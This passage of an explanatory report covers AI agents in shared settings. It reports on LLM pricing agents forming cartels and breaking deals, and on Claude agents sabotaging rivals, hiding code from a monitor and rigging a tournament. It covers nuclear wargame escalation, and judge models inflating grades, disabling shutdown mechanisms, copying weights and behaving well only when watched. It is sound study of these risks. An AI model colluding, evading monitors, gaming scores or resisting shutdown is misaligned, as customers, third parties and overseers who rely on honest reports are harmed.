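Language models don't need this training because they have already learned something about pricing. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent could see up to 100 rounds of both sellers' prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention cooperation or reveal that its competitor was also an AI.

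The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. One repeated the instruction to protect profitability, and the other stated that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Profits were close to those of a monopoly under the first prompt, while average profits under the second corresponded to an index of about 0.55. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the first prompt. The average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, for an index of 0.43. GPT-5.2 still set prices above the competitive level, but less profitably than GPT-4 had with the same prompt.

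One reason may be that the agents try to avoid price wars. In their notes, 221 of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran the next round again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. The researchers also erased some of the agent's other notes each time, but this can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. Plans to avoid price wars therefore raise prices, although the effect of a single sentence is small.

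The evidence that GPT-4 agents punish price cuts is weaker than the evidence that they keep prices high, and weaker than the evidence of punishment in the earlier experiment. When a rival's price was 10 cents lower, an agent with the first prompt typically charged only about 1 cent less in the next round. In another test, where the two agents had different prompts, the one that charged less earned more. Average responses to everyday price changes could understate the response to a sharp cut, so forcing one agent to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, would be a better test.

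Buyers can collude as well. Pairs of GPT-4 agents bid against each other for an item they valued equally, so competition should have pushed their bids up to nearly its full value. Each agent's profit averaged 11.5% of the item's value when the prompt pointed out that lower bids mean higher profits, and 0.6% when it pointed out that higher bids win more often. One sentence in their instructions could therefore determine whether Ana's and Ben's shopping assistants keep bids low.

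Agents can also avoid competing by selling different goods. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that competed in several goods divided up the market. If each good has only one main seller, customers gain little from comparing prices.

### What agents do when they can talk

Agents with a private channel can agree on prices directly. Anthropic ran pricing games in which three to eight agents had identical wholesale costs and each tried to maximise its own profit. Those with a private channel started colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

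When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic also counts this as collusion, but matching prices are much weaker evidence than an explicit agreement, because sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price under perfect competition. Price levels or profits would distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic's account of the games includes neither.

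The company Andon Labs runs a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena, in which AI agents manage competing vending machines at one location. In one round, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against agents running on Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. According to Inc., it organised a price cartel with competitors and told one of them that it was already coordinating with the GPT-5.2 agent.

Price-fixing deals between agents can be fragile. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes a July 2026 round in which the agents all bought drinks at $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it dropped its own price to $2.14.

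The repeated pricing game shows when this sort of cheating pays. Suppose the three machines sell 300 drinks a day between them. At $2.15, each machine sells 100 and makes $65. If Sol drops its price to $2.14 and every customer notices, it sells all 300 and makes $192. But if the other two respond the next day by selling at cost, Sol's profit disappears. Sol would then have made more by keeping the deal, provided it would have lasted at least three days.

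Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of Sol, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Many other decisions affected the balances, so this doesn't show that cheating was a mistake.

Willingness to collude varies even among one company's models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in an Arena contest with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes Opus 4.8 turning down a chance to collude because it was "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics instead. If these stated reasons are accurate, Opus 4.8 may be less reliable than Sonnet 4.5 in markets where it doesn't expect to get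 caught.

*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* also points out that a model can rationalise misconduct if it doesn't think its actions affect real people. Simulations may therefore overstate how readily agents would collude in real markets.

Differences between closely related models suggest that training plays a part, but tracing a tendency to particular training material is hard. Fish and colleagues say the origin of the models' aversion to price wars is an open question. They suggest that models may learn it from public documents about competition cases. If so, prosecuting collusion could make later models more likely to attempt it.

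### How fragile the collusion is

A stable market with two identical agents is close to ideal for collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) changed these conditions one at a time in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They mainly used a 32-billion-parameter version of the open-source model DeepSeek-R1, and ran each arrangement ten times for up to 1,000 rounds.

They stopped a run once all prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds in a row. The table gives their results by number of sellers. Its last two columns use a competitive price calculated for each number from their demand formula.

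| Sellers | Average rounds until the run stopped | Average price | Competitive price | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 542 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | Never within 1,000 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

Keppo and colleagues date the start of sustained collusion with a test that detects stable prices, whether high or low, and conclude that collusion fails with five sellers. Pairs of agents told to care only about immediate profit also passed the test, after an average of 159 rounds, while charging the competitive price. The count includes the 100 rounds of stable prices that the test requires, so two patient sellers typically settled on a price after about 95 rounds.

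The figures for larger groups also depend on the benchmark. The study compares every group with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, which makes the five sellers' prices appear only 3% too high. But competition among five sellers should lower the price to about $1.31, so the real excess is about 15%. It may be larger still, because for this group the study reports the lowest price in the final round. By the same calculation, four sellers overcharged about as much as two, and three charged roughly the monopoly price. Adding a fifth seller made prices less stable and somewhat lower, but they stayed above the competitive level.

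Other changes had a larger effect on the DeepSeek agents. When one of two agents cared only about immediate profit, prices were 10% above the competitive level instead of 22%. When one agent couldn't see its rival's past prices, they were 7% above it. This fits the theory, because a seller that can't see a price cut can't reliably punish it. If a rival notices each cut with probability $\rho$, two sellers of the same good need a $d$ of at least $1/(1+\rho)$ to sustain collusion. This minimum is 0.5 when the rival always notices and about 0.67 when it notices half the time.

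Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program brought prices to within 2% to 8% of the competitive level. The program kept changing its price and did not respond when the language model tried to keep prices stable. Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a smaller version made little difference, and prices still ended up 21% above the competitive level. The larger model tended to hold a steady price, and the smaller one learned to follow it.

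Differences between agents also weakened collusion in tests of a newer model, GPT-5-mini, but prices stayed well above the competitive level. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 36% when one agent was impatient and to 42% when one couldn't see its rival's prices. Both markups were still higher than the 22% that identical DeepSeek agents reached.

GPT-5-mini also seems to have been poor at setting prices in this market. The two patient agents averaged $2.31, well above the monopoly price of $1.92. The demand formula gives a collusion index of only about 0.14 at that price, because it drives away so many customers. The impatient pair made the opposite mistake and sold barely above cost. The old dispute over whether high prices reflect collusion or poor learning therefore also applies to language models. Customers pay too much in either case, but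 a company would be quicker to replace an agent whose high prices were losing it money.

### From simulations to real markets

How long these experiments' rounds would take in a real market depends on how often sellers change prices. Sellers that changed prices hourly would complete 195 rounds in about eight days and 1,000 in about six weeks, so a failure to settle within 1,000 rounds does not guarantee that they would not settle later. Real sellers also have different costs, face new competitors and sell many products, all of which could make coordination harder. But online sellers can often see one another's prices, and some may use the same model with similar instructions, which could make coordination easier.

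Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools. Adoption doesn't show that the tools collude, and Keppo and colleagues say these deployments are too recent to have produced much public data.

The closest real-world evidence comes from older pricing software. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and others, which found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only when all the local competitors used it. This suggests that the risk is greatest in small local markets where every seller has similar software. A market with many sellers nationally could therefore still contain many pairs of local competitors that collude. The petrol stations did not use language models, so the effect may be a different size for sellers that do.

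The experiments show that ordinary instructions can lead AI sellers to overcharge, but not how often this happens outside the laboratory. A useful field study would compare similar markets before any seller adopted language-model pricing, after one did, and after all did.

### Where competition law draws the line

Competition law typically targets agreements between rivals, as Calvano and colleagues note. High prices alone usually don't break it, and neither does responding independently to a competitor's public price. It therefore matters legally whether agents can communicate with each other. In Anthropic's games, agents agreed on minimum prices by message, which looks like a conventional cartel except that no person took part. If agents instead reach the same price by watching a public price list, there is no agreement to prosecute, even if their customers pay just as much.

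Even with a written agreement, it may be unclear who is responsible, because a company might not know that its agent had made a deal. In a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad, a senior official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, said, "'The model did it' is not compliance." He argued that a company can't claim to take compliance seriously if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. His remarks indicate how US prosecutors may approach such cases, but courts may decide differently.

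Authorities can also restrict the information that makes coordination possible. The Justice Department's 2026 settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted the use of competitors' private data in pricing algorithms. The data-access experiment by Keppo and colleagues gives this approach limited support, though they consider it direct evidence. The experiment hid past prices from only one of two sellers, while a rule against sharing private data would apply to all of them. Such a rule also wouldn't cover publicly available prices.

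Companies could tell their agents not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues gave agents this instruction, prices in most GPT-5-mini pairings fell well below the competitive level, almost to the cost of supply. The instruction worked, but it left sellers with almost no profit, so few companies would choose to use it. Keppo and colleagues also consider it impractical at present for regulators to check whether companies have given it.

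Collusion is hardest for the law to address when merchants act in good faith. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user into a cartel, the answer was no. Merchants could rely on that answer, give their agents ordinary instructions to maximise profit, and still end up overcharging together. The agents' written reasoning might help investigators, but much of it would look innocent. In the GPT-4 experiment, only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

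## How AI agents with conflicting goals fight

Agents with conflicting goals can gain by avoiding a fight, just as colluding sellers profit by avoiding a price war, because fighting wastes time, money or computing power that they could have shared. They sometimes fight anyway. Political scientists have long studied the same problem in wars between states, usually starting from a bargaining model that James Fearon set out in 1995.

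### Why a deal usually beats a fight

Suppose agents A and B both want the use of a server that is worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each spends 10 on the fight, win or lose. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each agent. Avoiding the fight saves them 20 in total, so any split that gives A more than 40 but less than 60 is better for both than fighting.

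The odds don't have to be even. If A wins with probability $p$ and a fight costs each side $c$, the two can agree on any share $x$ for A that satisfies

$$100p - c \le x \le 100p + c.$$

If A has an 80% chance of winning, for example, the range runs from 70 to 90. The stronger agent gets more, but a deal still exists because the range is always $2c$ wide, so unequal strength alone doesn't explain why agents fight.

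Agents can end up fighting because they disagree about who is stronger. Suppose A and B both want a resource worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If A puts its own chance of winning at 70% and B puts its own at 60%, A expects to gain 60 from a fight and B expects to gain 50. Together they demand at least 110, so no split of the 100 satisfies both. With these losses, a deal exists only if the two estimates add up to no more than 120%.

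Talking may not settle the disagreement, because each agent gains by exaggerating its chance of winning. If B believes the odds are even, it will let A have up to 60. If A convinces B that A's chance is 70%, B will let it have up to 80, so B has good reason to doubt A's claims. A could offer proof, but some advantages disappear once an agent reveals them. An agent that expects to win by using a stolen password can't show the password without giving its rival a chance to change it.

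Two copies of one model can have the same problem, because they may overrate their chances in the same way. If each copy puts its own chance at 65%, each demands 55, and again there is no deal. An agent that knows its rival is a copy would have a reason to lower its demand if it realized that the rival is probably just as confident and that they can't both be right.

### Promises that agents can't keep

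Agents that agree on their odds of winning may still fight if one can't trust the other to keep a deal. Suppose A and B both need the server for four months, each month of use is worth 100, and the winner of a fight keeps the server until the end. The odds are even now, but after the first month A will gain access rights that raise its chance of winning to 80%.

An equal split every month would give each agent 200. A fight now would give each an expected 0.5 × 400 − 10 = 190, so both prefer the equal split. But once A has its new rights, it can expect 0.8 × 300 − 10 = 230 from a fight over the last three months. It will then accept no less than that, which leaves B at most 70. Even if A lets B have the whole first month, B ends up with at most 170. B therefore does better by attacking immediately and getting an expected 190, which leaves both agents 10 worse off than the equal split. A would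 be willing to promise not to use its new strength, but B has no reason to believe the promise, because A will gain by breaking it.

A surprise attack creates a similar problem. If whoever strikes first wins 70% of the time, each agent can expect 60 from striking first. They can't divide 100 so that both get 60, so neither can safely wait, even though they agree on every number. An agent that locks a rival out of a computer gains this kind of advantage, because the rival can't then lock it out in return.

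Some prizes are also hard to divide. A program that has to run in one language can't run half in another. The agents could toss a coin to choose the language, which would be worth 50 to each, more than the 40 they expect from fighting. But this works only if the loser accepts the result, and the loser may still be strong enough to fight.

The model includes only the harm that the agents themselves care about. Suppose the fight over the server also harms the server's users by 50, because their website goes down. The total harm rises from 20 to 70, but the agents' demands don't change. If each agent counted half of the users' harm as its own, its harm from fighting would be 35 instead of 10. The two overconfident agents, with their estimates of 70% and 60%, would then demand only 35 and 25, leaving plenty of room for a deal.

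An agent may ignore even its own principal's costs. One that cares only about finishing its task treats the cost of fighting as zero. If both agents do this and agree that the odds are even, the only split they will both accept is 50 each. Slight overconfidence on either side would then leave no split acceptable to both.

### Three agents and one program

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment, inspired by a behaviour it had seen in real use, in which agents fought over a program. The company ran three instances of one Claude model in Claude Code, its programming tool, each with its own virtual machine. Each agent had to convert the same Python program, which ran on a fourth machine, to a different language, such as Rust, TypeScript or Go. The agents did not know about one another at first. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each model.

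An agent in this position finds that something keeps undoing its work. In every model tested, agents quickly assumed that others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging their rivals and protecting their own work. They disabled one another's accounts and left behind programs that repeatedly shut down rivals' software. Some agents disguised malicious code as another agent's, and some of the code could copy itself. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust version identify itself as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring program would ignore it.

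Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by outcome. An episode ended by *force* when one agent locked the others out, by *passivity* when all but one gave up, and by *truce* when all three agreed on a way to stop. In the fourth group, the agents never settled the conflict.

Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved when time ran out. Episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 episodes ended in a truce.

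That figure understates how aggressive Mythos 5 was. Anthropic reports that the Mythos models often locked their rivals out before making peace. Some episodes counted as truces because one agent, having already won by force, gave the others their access back. More capable agents seem to have been better both at taking control and at recognising that they should give it up. On a real server, a lockout could do damage before access was restored.

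Agents sometimes considered force even when they saw that it could do harm. One Mythos Preview agent described cutting off the others' access as "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed this against an endless contest that would make the program unusable for everyone, so harm to third parties became an argument for ending the fight quickly by force.

In many of the successful truces, agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They apologised in shared files, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", referring to a background program it had hidden. Removing the code probably mattered more than apologising. A program that keeps attacking rivals by itself will break a truce whatever its maker has promised,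 so deleting it makes the promise easier to believe.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a tournament to see which language ran the program best. The tournament let them settle a dispute over something they couldn't divide, but it also gave each agent a reason to rig the contest. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the agents for the other two languages accepted the result.

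The agents stopped fighting, but two of them had abandoned their instructions without asking the people who gave them. Someone who needed the program in Go might have preferred to hear about the conflict and decide what to do. In the truces where agents asked for a human, people could still make that decision. Agents that held tournaments made it themselves, which is a mild form of collusion.

### How much the agents' ignorance explains

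Anthropic gave the agents incompatible tasks and did not tell them about one another. Some early clashes were inevitable, because agents can't bargain with rivals they don't know exist. Given this set-up, the first overwritten file isn't evidence of how aggressive the agents were.

When the agents found their work undone, they assumed deliberate obstruction, although the cause could have been a software fault, an automatic restore or a colleague with other instructions. Many kept fighting after they had learned enough about their rivals to target them. All three were instances of the same model, so if one tended to suspect sabotage, the others were likely to as well. Each agent's countermeasures then gave its rivals better grounds for suspicion.

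The agents also had administrator rights over the shared machine. Without these rights, they could still have overwritten one another's work, but locking a rival out would have been much harder. Anthropic mainly attributes the worst escalation to a failure to consider other agents' goals, which it saw repeatedly in Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Its account doesn't include a test of this explanation, such as telling the agents at the start that two colleagues had conflicting instructions and changing nothing else. If the fighting stopped, ignorance would be the main cause; otherwise, the cause would have to be how the agents pursue their tasks.

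Hammond and colleagues expected conflict to persist or get worse as agents improve, because it stems from their goals. These results only partly support that prediction, since the newer models made peace far more often even though the goals were equally incompatible for every model. But the newer models also used force quickly, which is a reason not to rely on that trend, particularly if a principal had told them not to give up.

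### Two booksellers and a $23 million book

Programs can also drive each other to extremes even when nobody intends a conflict. In April 2011, two sellers on Amazon offered new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, for more than a million dollars each. The biologist Michael Eisen tracked the prices and worked out the rules behind them, which he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

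Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. One full round therefore multiplied both prices by

$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268,$$

a rise of nearly 27% a day. When Eisen had followed the page for about a day, the more expensive copy cost $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at this rate bring it to about $23.7 million, which matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 on April 18. Even from $134.97, the same rules would need only 51 rounds, or about seven weeks, to pass that figure.

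The sellers' aims hardly conflicted. Profnath apparently wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook did not own the book, but could rely on its good customer ratings to attract a buyer, then buy profnath's copy and keep the difference. That plan could have worked at $30 as well as at $3 million. Unlike the cartels in the previous section, the sellers gained nothing from the high prices, because nobody was likely to buy the book at those prices.

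The problem came from combining the two rules. Each kept one seller's price at a sensible distance from the other's, but neither considered anything else, such as what a reader might pay. If the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1, prices rise without limit, and if it is less than 1, they fall towards zero. An upper limit in either program would have stopped the rise.

On April 19, profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed with $134.97. But the pricing rules had not changed, and by April 23 the price was back up to $237.19 (Anderson, 2011, *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*).

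### The flash crash of 2010

A year earlier, interacting programs had contributed to a much more expensive failure. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell nearly 1,000 points, most of it within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss almost as fast. The fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney (2010).

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account, written by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators of futures and securities markets. The commissions took no position on its conclusions. According to the report, the sequence began at 2:32 p.m., when an investment company started selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track a broad index of US shares. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever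 the price.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, were among the first buyers. They soon tried to sell the contracts, often to one another. This raised trading volume, and the selling program responded by offering more. A program that follows volume doubles its sales when volume doubles, even if traders are only passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but increased their total holdings by only about 200.

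The fall then spread to individual shares. Many automated systems paused when prices moved sharply, which left even fewer buyers. Some shares sold for a cent, and others for $100,000. At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's safeguards stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and by 3:00 p.m. most shares had returned to more normal levels. The timing suggests that even a short interruption can break a feedback loop between fast programs.

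Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that not everyone in the industry accepted the findings. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which ran the E-Mini market, objected that the sale made up less than 9% of trading while it lasted, and less than 5% in the worst three and a half minutes. But the program was aiming for 9%, so its share would have stayed small however much harm it did. The exchange's better argument is that the program made more than half of its sales while prices were rising. The data firm Nanex added that the program always offered contracts above the current price and waited for buyers, which would make it an unlikely cause of a sudden drop.

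A person also manipulated the market. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing. He had allegedly placed large orders that he planned to cancel, to give a false impression of how many people wanted to sell. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. The futures regulator considered him at least significantly responsible for the imbalance of orders on the day of the crash. Critics doubted that one small trader could have caused a trillion-dollar crash.

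These accounts differ mostly about what started the fall. There is broader agreement that fast automated trading made it worse, although the exchange disputed that too and argued that automated traders had helped to stabilise the market. A 2014 paper from the futures regulator concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it. If that is right, looking for a single program that caused the crash would miss much of the explanation, because each trader's rush to sell was reasonable given what the others were doing.

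The booksellers' and traders' programs followed fixed rules, while a language model might notice that $23 million is an absurd price for a book and stop. But an agent that can notice a loop won't necessarily leave it, since the Claude agents that flooded a job queue could also reason.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also studied conflict by giving language models the role of national leaders. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, models ran invented countries in wargames. Most of them escalated, some began arms races, and a few games ended with the use of nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and hard to predict. Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, found that models could be more aggressive than human national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Both studies used models that are now several generations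 old.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do, then chose their actual actions without seeing each other's choice. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only that player knew it was an accident.

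| Highest steps reached, as a share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts or signals | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row overstates GPT-5.2's recklessness, because the model never chose all-out war. It chose a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of nuclear strikes in another, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in its single case. The rule may also have raised some of the other figures, since 86% of games included at least one accident.

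The games show why agents find it hard to learn each other's intentions. On average, players did what they had announced about 70% of the time, but the exceptions came at important moments. Claude built trust by keeping its word in 84% of its low-level moves, then went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of its more serious ones. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of those it played against the other models, but it won 75% of games with a deadline. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns, then ordered nuclear strikes on the 19th. This resembles defection in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Payne notes, though, that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the only cause of the change.

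After a nuclear threat or attack, opponents reduced their level of force only 25% of the time. No player chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing badly.

The structure of the game may partly explain what looks like a complete failure to bargain. Every game ended with a winner, decided either by knockout or by the final balance between the two sides. A player that gave up territory moved closer to defeat and got no obvious reward for the lives or money saved. In the bargaining model, a deal is attractive because both sides avoid the damage from fighting. A fairer test of whether models can reach a settlement would score each side separately and deduct the damage from both scores.

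Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models with single questions instead of games. They asked the models to recommend a course of action in 151 situations written by experts, and each model answered every version of each question five times. In the 76 situations about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

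These figures seem to contradict the nuclear strikes in most of Payne's games, but part of the gap arises because each game gave players many chances to strike. A game lasted about 16 turns on average, and a player with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 27% of games. That is still far below 64% to 86%, so repetition can't explain the whole gap. Payne's players also faced an opponent that was itself escalating, which a single question can't reproduce.

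The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may reflect real differences in nuclear policy rather than bias.

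A small follow-up let models reject the listed options and propose something else. On arms control, where the options were to cooperate or not, models rejected both in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. Models that never concede in a game with a winner may therefore still suggest a compromise when the format allows one.

The main objection to this research is that it tests simulated leaders, not deployed systems. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A military would also give a model particular instructions, documents and tools, which could change how it behaves. A model playing a president in a game may draw on the many books about nuclear strategy in its training data without being inclined to act the same way elsewhere. These are good reasons not to treat the percentages as forecasts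 of war.

That argument is weaker against the worry that models will influence the people who decide. Jensen and colleagues note that a model could shape the assessments and options that reach a leader without making the decision. A model that recommends a nuclear threat one day and diplomacy the next, given the same facts, is a problem even if a human makes the final decision. Militaries could also give agents more direct roles. An opinion article in War on the Rocks urges defence ministries to act before swarms of agents enter chains of command. To find out how much the simulations matter, researchers would need to test the systems that militaries actually configure, with the officers who would use them, and measure whether the advice changes their decisions.

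## What happens when AI systems test and judge one another

Developers use AI systems to attack, grade and watch other AI systems, mainly because people can't keep up with the work. An employee who read transcripts all day would see almost nothing of what Anthropic's 30,000 agents did in that time. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes how AI judges' labels now serve as rewards in training, shape a model's character, and can decide whether a human ever reviews a transcript. A biased judge can therefore change what later models learn without anyone noticing.

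### The loop of attack, response and score

Suppose the auction site where Ana and Ben buy cameras wants a model that detects fake listings. It could train one model against another:

1. **Attack.** The attacker writes a fake listing.
2. **Response.** The defender sees the fake among genuine listings and marks each one as real or fake.
3. **Score.** A scorer compares the marks with the site's record of which listings are fake.
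4. **Training.** The site rewards the attacker for every fake that gets through and the defender for every correct mark. Then the next round begins.

The defender improves because it is constantly trained on new fakes aimed at its current weaknesses, and nobody has to label them by hand. Training also needs genuine listings, since without them the defender could get a perfect score by marking everything as fake. Similarly, the attacker earns a reward for any listing the defender accepts, so it could write honest ones. To prevent this, the site needs to judge whether each listing would mislead a buyer. No record contains that answer, so the site might use a third model as the judge.

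Training AI systems against each other can improve answers as well as attacks. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), models learned to debate by playing against themselves, which made judges more accurate. Debaters can win by exposing each other's mistakes, which should make the judge's work easier. But the judge also has to avoid being misled by debaters trained to persuade it.

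One danger is that the loop improves attack as well as defence. The auction site ends up with a model that is very good at fraud, and if the attacker and defender share the same weights, anyone who obtains the defender also has that model.

Another danger is that both models learn to score well without getting better at their tasks. Suppose the scorer wrongly treats every listing without a returns policy as fraud. The attacker can then win with honest listings that lack one, and the defender learns to reject them. Both models' scores rise, but the finished filter turns away honest sellers.

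Such a habit can take over quickly. Suppose 1% of the attacker's listings exploit the scorer's mistake and earn a reward 90% of the time, while real fakes earn one 40% of the time. Let $q_t$ be the share of exploiting listings in round $t$. If training makes each kind of listing more common in proportion to its rewards, and the defender hasn't yet adapted, then

$$\frac{q_{t+1}}{1-q_{t+1}} = \frac{q_t}{1-q_t} \times \frac{0.9}{0.4}.$$

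The odds more than double each round, and after six rounds over half of the listings exploit the mistake.

A second scorer that catches 80% of these listings would cut their success rate to 18%, and they would die out. But if it catches only half of a subtler version, that version still succeeds 45% of the time and beats the honest method. Starting from 1%, the subtler version would become the majority in about 40 rounds. Anderson (2026) argues more generally in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that as long as bad behaviour earns high rewards, adding another AI grader puts pressure on models to hide it better, or even to collude against the grader. The more lasting remedy is to stop rewarding the behaviour, in this case by correcting the scorer's mistake about returns policies.

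The contest between AI systems can also spread outside the test environment, as it did several times in 2026. Better judging can fix these problems only if the judges report what they find.

### Judges that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026), a study from Berkeley and Santa Cruz, examined whether AI judges go easy on other models. It tested seven models and later added an eighth. Each model played a "critic" at a fictional company called OpenBrain and was given a task that, if done honestly, would get another model shut down. In one scenario, the critic graded 20 of the other model's answers, which the researchers had designed to fail. In another, it moved files off a server that was about to close, under a rule that excluded the other model's weights from the transfer. The critic learned from a company file or a stored memory how well the two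 had worked together, but nobody asked it to protect the other model.

All the models sometimes inflated grades, switched off the shutdown mechanism, copied weights to another server, or graded honestly only when they expected people to be watching.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports some of the highest rates of models protecting one another. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had worked well with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal. The other four of the original seven models, GPT-5.2, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, also protected their peers. Each Gemini figure is a peak for a single behaviour, so the two are weak evidence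 of how often a typical critic would cheat. Critics also protected models that had been uncooperative, but less often.

Gemini 3 Pro also protected itself more when it had a peer, disabling its own shutdown mechanism in an average of 31% of trials, compared with 1% when it had none.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, found the same general pattern with 50 runs per condition. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues then reran Gemini 3 Flash with their own unchanged set-up and got different results from their first run. Google may have updated the model in the meantime, in which case the 99.7% figure describes a version that nobody can test any more.

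The replication also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the critics protected people about as much as they protected AI systems, which is fairly strong evidence that loyalty to other AI systems doesn't explain the behavior. The result is less reassuring for a company that wants an honest grader, because a critic that protects everyone is no more useful than one that protects only AI systems.

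### The role-play objection

The scenarios may lead a model to role-play. A colleague with a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 faces deletion, and only the critic can save it, which resembles a story about loyalty. Potter and colleagues list role-play among the possible causes, along with patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm, and a real motive to preserve others. The result with human employees fits the role-play explanation well, since stories about saving a colleague are usually about people.

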